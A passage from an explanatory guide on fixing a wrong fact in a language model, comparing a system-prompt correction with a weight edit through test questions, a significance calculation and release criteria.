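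| Same subject | Where did Sunak go to university? | Oxford and Stanford |
| Similar subject | Where was Keir Starmer born? | London |
| Old answer in the prompt | A paragraph about Sunak's work in London, then the question | Southampton |
| Task that uses the fact | Write a short biography of Sunak | Any birthplace it gives is Southampton |

Many people were born in Southampton, so the reversed test uses a pair of yes/no questions. Each row should contain many questions, and the operator should keep some wordings out of any text used to make the edit. The operator must also run every test on the unedited model, because otherwise they can't tell damage from an answer that was already wrong.

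An operator can try correcting the model through its system prompt before editing its weights. Adding "Rishi Sunak was born in Southampton" takes a minute. If the model then passes the tests, the operator may not need an edit. If it doesn't, its score is the baseline that an edit has to beat.

Editing a copy of the model lets the operator go back to the original weights. To correct a single fact, such as a birthplace, a locate-then-edit method is a reasonable first attempt. Training on varied documents is more promising if the model has to use the fact in other tasks. An operator with several corrections should apply them as one batch and test the whole batch.

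**Compare the two fixes on the same questions.** People or a separate model should judge complete, freely written answers. The questions on which both fixes succeed or both fail don't help to choose between them. Suppose they differ on 15 questions, and the prompt is right on 12 of these and the edit on 3. If the fixes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of

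2 · (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

so the prompt is probably better. (Rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the real evidence weaker than this figure suggests.) The operator should also run a general exam and a test in the model's main field of use. Medical edits sometimes harmed medical knowledge far more than other subjects.

An edit is worth releasing if it corrects the error across the tests, breaks few answers that were right before, and either works better than a correction in the prompt or is needed because the operator can't control the prompt. If the two fixes score about the same, the prompt is safer because it is easier to withdraw. The acceptable number of broken answers depends on the harm they could do, so the limit should be much stricter for wrong drug doses than for wrong birthplaces.

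After release, the operator should rerun the tests whenever anyone edits or fine-tunes the model. Keeping a record of each corrected fact, its source and its date also helps the next operator tell an outdated edit from a current one.
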